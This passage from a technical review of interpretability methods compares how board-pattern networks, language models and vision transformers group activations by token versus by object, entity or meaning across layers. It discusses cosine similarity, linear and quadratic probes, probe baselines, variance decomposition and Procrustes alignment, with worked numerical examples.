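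A researcher may have good reason to exclude failed runs, but should identify them by training loss or accuracy on the boards, never by d. The chart can still show the excluded runs in another colour.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most developers release large language models from only one training seed, and suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 models for researchers who need more. With a single model, we can still resample texts or entities, but the resulting interval applies only to that model.

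## Reading the pattern across layers

Comparing same-object and same-token pairs at every stage shows where in the network each grouping appears. In the board networks of Ferry and colleagues, representations of visible object tiles start with no grouping by object, group by object most strongly in the attention updates, and are grouped by token after the last layer. Language models share parts of this pattern, but their late layers behave differently, and some of the differences come from how researchers record and measure the activations.

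### The board networks, stage by stage

| Point in the network | Grouping of visible object tiles |
|---|---|
| Starting embeddings | By token; none by object |
| Attention updates | By object, more strongly than at other stages |
| Last attention update | By object, clearly enough to see in a plot |
| Output of the last layer | Strongly by token |

As part of the evidence for the last two rows, Ferry and colleagues plotted the visible object tiles from 1,000 boards along the two directions in which the activations varied most, once for each of the two stages. They coloured each plot by object and by token. The tiles clustered by object at the last attention update and by token at the output of the last layer. Two directions out of 64 could mislead, but the cosines over all 64 units also showed tiles of the same object converging at some stages. Across runs, the convergence was strongest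 at the attention updates.

Background tiles followed a similar pattern. The representations of tiles with different background tokens stayed close to each other through most of the network and moved apart at the last stage, where the network has to predict each tile's background token.

Results on fuzzy objects, which have two versions with partly different tokens, also suggest that the attention updates represent the object. A probe trained to identify objects from one version identified them perfectly from the other, at both the second and third attention updates.

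A probe could decode the object almost perfectly from the first attention update onward, but at many of these stages the object has little effect on similarity. The curve of d shows how strongly the object affects similarity compared with the token, so d can rise and fall while the information about the object remains.

### Compressing tokens and unpacking them

Ferry and colleagues propose that the network works in two phases. It first compresses the visible tokens into two pieces of information for each tile, the object it belongs to and its place within that object. It then unpacks this information to produce a token. They compare the process to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and rebuilds the input from it.

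Object and place together determine the token, so they are enough for the network to fill in a hidden tile. A tile can receive information from other tiles only up to the last attention update, because the MLP that follows works on each position separately. Any information the network needs about the object has to reach the tile by then, which may be why the grouping is so clear at this stage.

The proposal also requires the object and the place to be available together. Place could not be read from the last attention update, but it could be read from the MLP input, which is the running sum after the network adds that update. At this stage, Ferry and colleagues trained a probe to identify the object using tiles from eight of the nine places, and it was perfectly accurate on the ninth. A probe for place, tested on an object it had not seen in training, was right more than 80% of the time.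 The network therefore represents the two largely independently, so a later step could combine any object with any place.

Composite objects add a second round of compression. On boards where one of the four component objects was completely hidden, a probe could identify the component objects of visible tiles from the first attention update. From the second attention update onward, a probe could identify the whole composite, but only from the hidden tiles. This order fits a network that first recognises the visible components, uses them to recognise the composite, and then works out the missing component and its tokens.

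The evidence for unpacking is stronger for hidden tiles than for visible ones. Hidden tiles all start from the same embedding, but the embeddings of visible tiles may still be in the running sum at the end. If so, their clusters by token at the output could partly reflect information that the network never compressed away.

### Attention updates and running sums

A peak in the attention updates does not imply a peak in the running sum, because each update leaves out what the sum already contained. Suppose each token and each object has its own direction, all perpendicular to one another. A tile starts as a vector of length 1 in its token's direction. Each of three attention sublayers adds a vector of length 0.4 in the object's direction. The first two MLPs add nothing, and the last adds a vector of length 2 in the token's direction.

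| Vector | Same-object pair | Same-token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each attention update | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Running sum after the first attention update | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Running sum after the second | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Running sum after the third | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Running sum after the last MLP update | 0.14 | 0.86 |

All three updates group perfectly by object, but the running sum groups by token until the third update. Plotting both on a single curve produces a zigzag, even though the object part of the running sum only grows. This partly explains the peaks that Ferry and colleagues found at the attention updates. To see how grouping develops with depth, we need to compare attention updates only with other attention updates, and layer outputs only with other layer outputs.

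The last row shows that similarity can fall without any loss of information. The object part of the running sum has length 1.2 both before and after the last MLP. Same-object pairs become less similar only because the token part grows from 1 to 3. In real networks, too, a late decline in grouping by object can mean either that the network has removed the object information or that it has added something larger.

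The language-model studies below recorded the running sum, usually at the output of each layer. Their curves therefore correspond to the layer outputs of the board networks, not to the attention updates. Ferry and colleagues found that grouping by object was strongest in the attention updates and less pronounced in the layer outputs.

### How training affects token identity

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) described a similar loss and return of token identity in text, four years before the board study. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture and starting weights on the same English sentences. One learned to translate, one to predict the next word, and one to fill in masked words, which is the task closest to the board task.

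To measure how much each layer's activations revealed about the input token, they collected 5 million activations for the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces. They sorted these into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token. The results differed by task:

- In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer.
- In the translation model, it also fell, but much less.
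- In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

Voita and colleagues call the two phases of the masked-word model context encoding and token reconstruction. They attribute the recovery to the surrounding context, which attention brings in from other positions. Without information from other positions, processing a vector cannot restore information that the vector has lost.

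They also confirmed the pattern without mutual information. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of words with similar embeddings, such as "is", "are", "was" and "were". They checked how many of an activation's nearest neighbours came from the same word. The curves had nearly the same shape as before. The results also held for other training sets and starting weights.

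Both methods rely on distances over the whole activation, so a "loss" of token identity may only mean that, as with the invented vectors above, the token information is still present but small compared with what the network has added. The study did not measure objects, so it supports only the token half of the compression account. It shows that training to fill in blanks can make token identity less prominent in the middle layers and more prominent at the end. In the masked-word model, the influence of neighbouring words on similarity followed the opposite course, rising until the second layer and then falling.

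The last layer of a next-word model has to represent the word that follows, so its representations need not return to grouping by the current token. Voita and colleagues found that information about the next word built up as information about the current one declined. We should therefore not expect such a model to show the strong grouping by current token that appears at the end of the curve in the board networks.

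### Ambiguous names and variable names

Sakata and colleagues ran the most direct language-model counterpart to the board comparison. They tested whether five models (GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B) group names by the entity they refer to. The data contained 164,516 sentences that mention 7,877 entities, each at least five times.

An *ambiguous* name refers to several entities, like a token that appears in several objects. The study measures a name's ambiguity by the entropy of its distribution over entities. "Oxford" referred to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each, which gives about 1.7 bits. "Ohio" referred to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives about 0.3 bits.

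A *variable* entity is like an object with several tokens, because its names look different. Variability is the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one edit in five characters, or 0.2. "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" are names for the same team, which has a variability above 0.8.

Left-to-right models can't use the words after a name when representing it, so Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice. They recorded the representation of the name's last token in the second copy, when the model had already processed the full sentence.

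### Purity and inverse purity

The study scores the grouping with two measures borrowed from cluster analysis. The procedure first averages all the activations for an entity to find its centre. It then assigns every activation to the nearest centre. The *class* of an entity is the set of activations that really refer to it, and its *cluster* is the set of activations closest to its centre. For an entity e:

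purity(e) = |Cluster(e) ∩ Class(ê)| / |Cluster(e)|

inverse purity(e) = |Cluster(e) ∩ Class(e)| / |Class(e)|

Here ê is the most common entity in the cluster, usually e itself, and the vertical bars mean the number of activations. Purity falls when other entities' activations get into the cluster, and inverse purity falls when the entity's own activations end up elsewhere. The overall scores are averages weighted by the size of each cluster or class. The F1 score combines them:

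F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose ten activations refer to Georgia the country. Eight are nearest to the country's centre and two to the state's. Four activations that refer to the state are also nearest to the country's centre. The country's cluster then contains twelve activations, so its purity is 8/12, or 0.67. Its inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.80, and the F1 score is 0.73.

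Because of the weighting, the overall inverse purity is the share of activations nearest to their own entity's centre. The scores for ambiguous names show whether activations for one name separate by entity, and the scores for variable names show whether activations for one entity stay together. Unlike d, these measures do not compare same-object with same-token pairs, so they do not give the size of the entity's effect relative to the name's.

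### Why 20 dimensions

Sakata and colleagues found that the F1 score is unreliable for vectors with many dimensions. Random vectors, which contain no information about any entity, scored 0.01 with 20 dimensions, 0.30 with 200 and 0.99 with 4,096.

This happens because each activation contributes to its own entity's centre. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. If an entity has five such vectors of length 1, each is at a squared distance of about 0.8 from their shared centre and about 1.2 from the centre of five unrelated vectors. Every vector is then closest to its own entity's centre, even though the vectors are random. With only 20 dimensions, chance alignments with some of the other 7,876 centres are large enough to hide this difference.

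The study therefore reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. This reduced accuracy only slightly. For Llama-2 7B, the F1 score was 0.93 with all 4,096 dimensions and 0.91 with 20.

However, LDA uses the entity labels, so it favours grouping by entity, just as choosing the ten most object-informative units does on the boards. To avoid circularity, researchers would need to fit LDA on some sentences and score it on others. Sakata and colleagues describe such a split for their probe but not for LDA. Their random vectors don't test for this problem, because they generated the vectors directly with 20 dimensions instead of reducing them with LDA. A stricter baseline would apply the same reduction to activations from an untrained network.

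### Scores by layer

The study plotted F1 against ambiguity and against variability, then summarised each curve by the area under it. This area is unrelated to the AUC for comparing pairs of cosines. Three baselines help to interpret it:

| Baseline | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector for every occurrence | 0.666 | 0.003 |
| A random vector for every distinct name | 0.375 | 0.413 |
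| FastText, a fixed learned vector for each word | 0.352 | 0.611 |

The scores in the two columns are not comparable because they come from differently arranged data. An ambiguous name has only a few possible entities, so chance and the bias towards an activation's own centre have a large effect. This is why even random vectors score 0.666.

In Llama-2 7B, both scores rose steeply in the first few layers:

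| Layer | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 0.695 |
| 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| 16 | 0.844 | 0.761 |
| 24 | 0.860 | 0.686 |
| 32 | 0.877 | 0.635 |

The rise for ambiguous names overstates how much the model learns about the entity. At layer 0, all occurrences of a name have the same vector, so the model scores close to the baseline with one vector per name. Once attention makes the occurrences differ, for any reason, the score could rise towards the 0.666 of random vectors. The increase above 0.666 is better evidence that the model separates entities, and most of it is already present at layer 1.

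Some of the rise for variable names comes from the model combining the tokens in each name. The study recorded only the last token's activation, so at layer 0 the activation for "Māori All Blacks" contains no information about "Māori". When Sakata and colleagues instead averaged the activations of all the tokens in a name, Llama-2 7B scored higher at layer 0, but the comparison between models hardly changed.

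After layer 8, the two scores diverge. Ambiguous names stay well separated through the last layer, where the score in all five models is within about 0.01 of its peak. For variable names, the score in the four larger models falls by 0.16 to 0.18 from its peak, and Llama-2 7B ends only slightly above FastText, which ignores context. In GPT-2, the variable-name score peaks at 0.663 and falls by only 0.02.

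Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with grouping by entity in late layers. This would explain why different mentions of a team drift apart, since different words follow them. It also fits the stable score for ambiguous names, because text about a country and text about a US state tend to continue differently. But separating the few entities that share a name also requires less precision than keeping an entity's mentions apart from thousands of others, so the score for ambiguous names may be less sensitive to late changes.

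### Ambiguous words in the middle layers

Scott and colleagues followed individual words with two meanings through three next-word models. They measured the cosine distance between the word's activations in two sentences, and here the separation did decline in late layers:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
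| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

These values are for homonyms such as "bank". Words with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device, gave similar curves. In Qwen, the distance rose again in the last layer.

The study also converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next word, as if that layer were the last. The predictions for the two sentences grew further apart throughout the network. In GPT-2, their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. The predictions therefore diverged while the activations became more similar. The researchers kept only sentence pairs that led to different predictions, which makes some divergence at the end inevitable, but their threshold of 0.5 was far below these values.

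So the two meanings can stay distinct even as the cosine distance falls. A growing component along a common direction would lower the distance without removing any difference between the activations. This is plausible in GPT-2, where Ethayarajh found very high cosines between unrelated words in the last layer.

For some of the sentences, the distance also may not reflect meaning. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so a left-to-right model's activation for "bank" can't reflect which kind of bank it is. The distance between this activation and the one for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" comes from the words before "bank". Sakata and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating each sentence.

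This study covers only same-token pairs. To tell whether the late layers group by word more than by meaning, we would also need pairs of different words with the same meaning, such as "bank" and "shore".

### Meaning and sentence structure

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) made this second kind of comparison, but with whole sentences. For example, they paired "We must carefully observe the rules" with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care", and also with "We can barely see the stars", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. They used about 2,000 sentences and the language model DeepSeek-V3.

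Instead of cosines between pairs, they compared the sentences' neighbourhoods. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour among the original sentences. They then checked how the corresponding paraphrase ranked among the neighbours of the first sentence's paraphrase. Repeating this in the other direction gives:

similarity = 1 − (R₁ + R₂)/N²

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the ranks in the two directions, and N is the number of sentences. If the two sets are unrelated, the ranks average about N/2, which gives a similarity of zero. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is almost 1. A direction common to all activations doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the distances between them unchanged.

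Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity from the middle layers onward, until a clear drop in the last layer. Sentences with the same structure were similar throughout the network, with values above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the activations of the last six tokens into one vector.

When the tokens' activations were averaged instead, similarity fell between sentences with the same structure, though it stayed above 0.4, and rose between sentences with the same meaning. Averaging removes word order, which sentences with the same structure share and paraphrases often don't. The method of combining tokens can therefore favour one kind of grouping before the comparison begins.

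Information about meaning and structure was also partly separable. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the representations of a sentence's translations into six languages to estimate the direction of its meaning, then removed that direction from the English sentence's representation. This had no significant effect on similarity in structure, but removing the direction for structure had a stronger effect on similarity in meaning.

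A paraphrase pair is only roughly equivalent to a same-object pair, because paraphrases usually share some words ("rules" in the example) and match in overall meaning rather than token by token. But the low values in the early layers suggest that the shared words alone do not explain the high values in the middle layers.

### A hidden rule shared by several words

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used a task in which every token appears in every context. A language model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", answers "left" or "right", and receives a reward if the answer is correct. The correct answer for every word is reversed between two hidden contexts. The context changes without warning, so after one unexpected error the model can infer that the answers for the other three words have also changed.

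Each of the four words appears in both contexts, as a tile can appear in several patterns. A context is a state of the task rather than an object, but the underlying question is similar. Zeng and Wang recorded activations from Llama and Qwen models just before each answer. They tested whether a classifier trained to distinguish the contexts using two of the words could still do so with other words. They also measured how close to parallel the shifts between contexts were for different words.

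Information about the word was strong from the lower layers upward. Classifiers could tell two words apart 99% of the time on average across layers, whether or not the model had inferred the change of context. Information about the context increased with depth and was strongest in the top third of the layers studied. There, classifiers that had to generalise to new words identified the context with 81% accuracy in sessions where the model had not inferred the change and 92% in sessions where it had.

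Differences between models may partly explain the difference between sessions. Larger models inferred the change more often, and the context was also easier to read from their activations. This confound does not affect the increase with depth.

In this task, the network can't replace token information with context information, because the correct answer depends on both. This resembles the MLP input in the last layer of the board networks, where the object and the place must both be available. The study did not include the final layer, so its results can't show whether either kind of information becomes less prominent there.

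### What the studies share and where they differ

| Study | Training task | Most prominent grouping by object, meaning or context | At the end of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry and colleagues | Fill in hidden tiles | Attention updates, clear at the last one | Strong grouping by token |
| Sakata and colleagues, variable names | Predict the next word | About a fifth of the way through | Weaker |
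| Scott and colleagues | Predict the next word | Middle layers | Weaker by cosine, but predictions differ most |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Predict the next word | Middle layers | Drop in the very last layer |
| Zeng and Wang | Predict the next word | Top third | Not measured |

In all five studies, grouping by something other than the token becomes stronger after the first layers. Some increase is unavoidable, because the embeddings contain no information about context. The evidence for a later decline is less consistent, and the peak ranges from a fifth of the way through the network to its top third.

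Some of that variation probably reflects how much context a task requires. A few nearby words are often enough to identify which Georgia is meant, and attention can collect them in one or two layers. Inferring a hidden rule requires relating an error to words and answers from several earlier trials, which may take more steps.

Training also affects the pattern. In Voita and colleagues' experiment, token identity returned in the top layers only when the model had learned to fill in masked words, although the architecture and sentences were the same. When Zeng and Wang further trained models on sequences from their own task, the context became easier to read in the middle and higher layers, but not in the lower ones.

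The choice of measure matters most in the late layers. Cosine distance showed the two meanings of a word converging well before the last layer, whereas neighbour ranks showed different words with the same meaning staying close until the last layer. These results are compatible because they compare different kinds of pairs, and only cosine distance is affected by a direction that the vectors share. If both results hold in a single model, same-token pairs and same-object pairs can be highly similar in the same late layers.

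Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing at once. The board networks differ from the language models in training task, size, data and which vectors the researchers recorded. A direct test would train two sets of board networks on the same patterns, one to fill in hidden tiles and one to predict the next tile from the previous ones. It would record both the attention updates and the running sums in each set. If the late grouping by current token comes from the training task, it should be strong in the first set and weaker in the second, where the final layer has to represent the next tile instead.

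## Checking the result with other measures

Average cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest components of an activation. If the object accounts for only a small part of the activation, same-object pairs can score no higher than unrelated pairs, even when the object is easy to decode from the activations. Other measures can detect this information, but each needs its own baseline.

### Reading the object with a linear probe

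A linear probe calculates a score for every object and picks the object with the highest score:

score for object k = wₖ · x + bₖ

Here x is the activation, wₖ is a learned list of weights (one per unit), and bₖ is a learned offset. For ten objects and 64 units, the probe learns 650 numbers. Training fits them to labelled activations while the network stays fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new boards.

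A probe's weights are learned, so training can give zero weight to anything unrelated to the object. Suppose each activation is the sum of a token vector of length 10 and an object vector of length 1, and the vectors for all tokens and objects are perpendicular to one another. Two activations that share only a token then have a cosine of about 0.99, and two that share only an object have a cosine of about 0.01. The activations cluster almost entirely by token, but a probe that uses only the object vectors identifies the object correctly every time.

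The board networks of Ferry and colleagues show a milder version of this disagreement. Probes were almost perfectly accurate at stages where activations clustered only partly by object. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the object makes up 1% of an activation or most of it.

Testing a probe on a different kind of activation from the one it was trained on gives more information. In the fuzzy-object experiment, Ferry and colleagues trained a probe on one version of each object and tested it on the other. At the second and third attention updates, the probe classified every tile correctly, including those whose token had changed, so the same weights work for both versions. But those tiles had mostly the same neighbours in both versions, so the result doesn't show that the probe would recognise an object from entirely different tokens.

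The researchers trained a separate probe on the hidden tiles. If it had succeeded where the visible-tile probe failed, the hidden tiles would contain the information but in different directions. The visible-tile probe was perfect on hidden tiles at the attention updates where visible tiles had grouped by object, so the information lies in the same directions for both kinds of tile at those updates.

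### What a probe has to beat

With ten equally common objects, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. A probe can do better from the token alone because the objects contain different mixtures of tokens. If it always chooses the object in which that token occurs most often, it is right about 27% of the time for randomly drawn patterns. A probe on the starting embeddings measures this baseline, and Ferry and colleagues include those embeddings in their plot of probe accuracy.

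Language-model studies often lack such a baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on a model's activations for names to predict where places are and when historical figures died. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that often occur near it. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name.

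The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On the released data, which cover 39,585 places and 37,539 people, the static embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B improved on these scores, reaching 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. But its layer 0, before any attention, already gave 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude.

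Barenholtz also tested vectors that belong to an entity instead of a word. A method called Wikipedia2Vec learns one vector for each Wikipedia article as well as one for each word, from the same text. The difference between the two shows how much a fixed vector gains from belonging to the right object instead of the words in its name:

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
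| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

These R² values cover only items that have an entity vector. The comparison favours entity vectors in one respect, because the researcher specifies which entity is meant, whereas a language model must infer it from the name.

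A high R² can also come from a coarser property than the one the probe is supposed to read. Probes trained to predict a place's coordinates had mostly learned which country it is in. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the R² for any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, every set of vectors predicted that continent's coordinates worse than the average of those coordinates would have.

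Removing the most obvious words from the data doesn't remove this kind of cue. In another test, a language model wrote stories about characters feeling one of 12 emotions, with instructions not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms. Averaged static vectors still identified the emotion in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Even without any training stories, the vectors for the emotion words alone identified it in 28% to 33% of stories.

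Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding can't show whether a language model has a model of the world or only associations between words. For the boards, a comparable baseline would be a probe on the average starting embedding of all the visible object tiles. This probe would probably do very well because the patterns contain different mixtures of tokens. Near-perfect accuracy at the first attention update is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises patterns. The grouping of individual tiles at the last attention update is harder to explain by token mixtures, though it too needs the untrained network as a control.

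### Asking about pairs

A linear probe for objects needs a fixed list of objects. A pair probe instead takes two activations and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object, so it also works for objects that never appeared in its training data. Li and colleagues used pair probes on vision transformers and compared several formulas, including these two:

linear: σ(w · x + w · y + b)

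quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b)

The function σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. In the quadratic formula, W is a table of learned weights. The probe multiplies each unit of x by each unit of y, weights each product by the corresponding entry of W, and adds the results.

A small example shows why the linear formula fails. Let the first unit of an activation be 3 or −3 depending on the token, and the second be 1 or −1 depending on the object:

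| Pair | Cosine | Sum of the second units | Product of the second units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (−3, 1): both in object A | −0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, −1) and (−3, −1): both in object B | −0.8 | −2 | 1 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1): same token, different objects | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

A linear probe adds the two activations' scores. Here the sum for different objects lies between the sums for the two same-object pairs, so no threshold separates same-object pairs from different-object pairs. The product of the scores separates them perfectly, while the cosine gives the opposite answer because the token unit is larger. A quadratic probe, which computes xᵀWy, can learn to give the token unit no weight. An ordinary dot product is the special case in which each unit is multiplied only by its counterpart and all units have equal weight.

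Li and colleagues trained their probes on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a set of labelled scene photographs. A probe that always answered "different objects" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The quadratic probe performed best from the middle layers onward. A version that multiplied each unit only by its counterpart was less accurate, which suggests that the information is spread over combinations of units. Classifying each patch separately and then comparing the results was also less accurate.

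The results for the quadratic probe depend strongly on how the model was trained:

| Model | Depth of the peak (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | Accuracy at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% |
| ViT-L trained on image labels | 0.39 | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 82.9% |
| MAE | 0.13 | 76.3% |

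DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different views of one image, and CLIP learns to match images with captions. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden patches, which makes it the closest of these models to the board networks. Yet it has the weakest result, below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues obtained by just thresholding the distance between patch embeddings. Learning to fill in gaps evidently doesn't guarantee a strong representation of objects. In photographs, the colours and textures of nearby patches may be enough to fill in most gaps, but in the random tile patterns, nearby tiles don't help in this way.

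The 90.2% also calls for some caution, because comparing it with 72.6% doesn't account for Singal's finding that such probes do worse on patches of the same object that are far apart.

Li and colleagues also tested cosine similarity with a single trained offset, and report that the quadratic probe finds structure that similarity alone can't explain. But their formula as printed, σ(−cos(x, y) + b), gives more similar patches a lower probability of belonging to the same object. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the test understates how well cosine similarity works.

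### Two identical cars

Identical-looking objects are hard for any similarity measure to tell apart. Li and colleagues built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, then applied the quadratic probe for DINOv2-Large at each layer. In early layers, the probe's answers depended on surface features such as the colour red. By the middle layers, it increasingly separated the objects, including the identical cars. In later layers, it classified all the red cars as the same object.

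In a simpler image of two identical cars and a boat, the probe correctly gave pairs of patches from different cars a probability near 0 of belonging to the same object before layer 12. The probabilities then rose, and by the final layer many were close to 1. A patch's position in the image also became harder to decode late in the network, with a marked increase in error at layer 21. Only location distinguishes the two cars, so Li and colleagues suggest that the network discards location information once it is no longer useful.

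Probe accuracy on photographs was highest at layer 18, where the representations of the identical cars were already merging. The two results are compatible because photographs rarely contain exact copies, so a probe can do well on average by separating a car from a road, even if it can no longer separate one car from another. A test of whether representations distinguish individual objects should include pairs of different objects of the same kind, with accuracy on those pairs reported separately. The car images are only illustrations, so it is still unknown how often this late merging occurs.

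### Splitting activations into components

The measures so far treat token and object separately. A variance decomposition estimates how much each contributes, and also whether the effect of one depends on the other. Houghton and colleagues applied it to words used in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and wrote every average as a sum:

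M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the grand mean, α(i) is the effect of the item (the word), β(c) is the effect of the class, and γ(i, c) is their interaction, which is the remainder. On the boards, the item would be the token and the class would be the object.

Suppose that tiles 3 and 5 both occur in patterns A and B, with these average activations:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Mean |
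|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 3 | (7, 5) | (7, −1) | (7, 2) |
| Tile 5 | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 4) | (4, 0) | (4, 2) |

The grand mean is (4, 2). Subtracting it from the row means gives (3, 0) for tile 3 and (−3, 0) for tile 5. Subtracting it from the column means gives (0, 2) for pattern A and (0, −2) for pattern B. Adding the effects of tile 3 and pattern A to the grand mean gives (7, 4), but the actual average for tile 3 in A is (7, 5), so the interaction is (0, 1). In the other three cells it is (0, 1) or (0, −1).

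The squared lengths are 9 for the token, 4 for the object and 1 for the interaction, for a total of 14. The token therefore accounts for 64% of the structure, the object for 29% and the interaction for 7%. The interaction is nonzero because moving from A to B changes tile 3 three times as much as tile 5.

Comparing same-object with same-token pairs would miss the interaction. After we subtract the grand mean, the average dot product is −6 for same-object pairs and 4 for same-token pairs. Without the interaction, the averages would be −5 and 5, so the gap is 10 either way.

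With this method, noise makes every component look larger, because squared lengths can't be negative. Suppose each average in the table comes from ten recordings with a total variance of 40. The error in each average then has a squared length of about 40/10 = 4. In a two-by-two table, the decomposition spreads this evenly over the grand mean and the three effects, about 1 each. The interaction's squared length would be about 2 instead of 1, and its share about 12% instead of 7%.

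Houghton and colleagues correct for this by splitting the recordings in half and estimating every component in each half. They take the dot product of the two estimates instead of the squared length of one. The true component is the same in both halves, but the errors are independent and cancel on average. In simulated data with an interaction share of 10%, the method estimated the share at 10.1% from 24 recordings per cell. The estimate stayed close to 10% even when the variation between contexts was 50 times as large as the variation between words and classes.

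They applied the method to three Pythia models and three models trained on BabyLM, a small collection of text of the kind available to children. The data covered 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. In the deepest layer, the shares across the six models were:

| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
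| Grammatical class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The shares for class and interaction both increased with depth. At layer 0, the interaction was below 1% in every model, as expected, because a word starts from the same embedding in both classes.

All these shares describe variation between averages, which leave out most of the effect of individual sentences. In the deepest layer, the word explained 19% to 38% of the total variation between single activations, the class 1% to 3%, and the interaction 2% to 8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular context.

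Because the word's share is so large, average cosine similarity would show these activations grouping by word, not by class. But probes can still identify the class accurately. For the largest Pythia model, Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test for subjects and objects gave 84%. Some of the information about class is therefore specific to each word, and a single direction for all words would miss it.

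An interaction can arise even when the training data contain none. In small networks trained on an artificial language without interactions, the method detected an interaction in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. These interactions were tiny, with a median share of 0.6% in the widest networks, and appeared only in networks with a nonlinear step.

Applying the decomposition to the boards would take some care, because about 39% of the token-object combinations never occur. The simplest solution is to compare two objects at a time, using only the tokens they share.

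### The same structure in different directions

Cosine similarity compares directions, so it is low when a network represents the same thing in different directions for different tokens. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied a clear case of this by training transformers on sequences of moves from Othello, a game on an 8 by 8 board in which players capture each other's pieces. One network learned both the ordinary game and a version called Iago, which has the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so a token that means one square in the ordinary game means another in Iago. The object here is the state of the board, and different tokens can lead to the same state.

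The researchers trained separate linear probes for each version to tell whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece, or held the opponent's piece. Each version had three directions for each of 64 squares, or 192 in total. Corresponding directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, the same as for random directions. This evidence alone would suggest that the network has two unrelated representations of the board.

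*Procrustes alignment* tests whether a single rotation, possibly with a reflection, turns one set of directions into the other. It finds the rotation that brings corresponding directions as close together as possible overall. Because a rotation preserves the angles between directions in a set, the two sets can match perfectly only if those angles are the same in both.

For example, suppose one set of directions on a flat surface is at 0°, 30° and 90°, and a second set is at 100°, 130° and 190°. Each corresponding pair has a cosine of −0.17, but rotating the first set by 100° makes all three match. If the second set were at 100°, 170° and 190°, no rotation would match all three.

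Aligning the directions for ordinary Othello and Iago at each layer raised their average cosine from 0.03 to 0.98. The same procedure raised the average cosine for randomly shuffled directions to 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even unrelated sets much closer together. The 0.98 should therefore be compared with 0.68. This problem would be worse if we aligned ten object averages on the boards, because ten random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can turn any set of perpendicular directions into any other.

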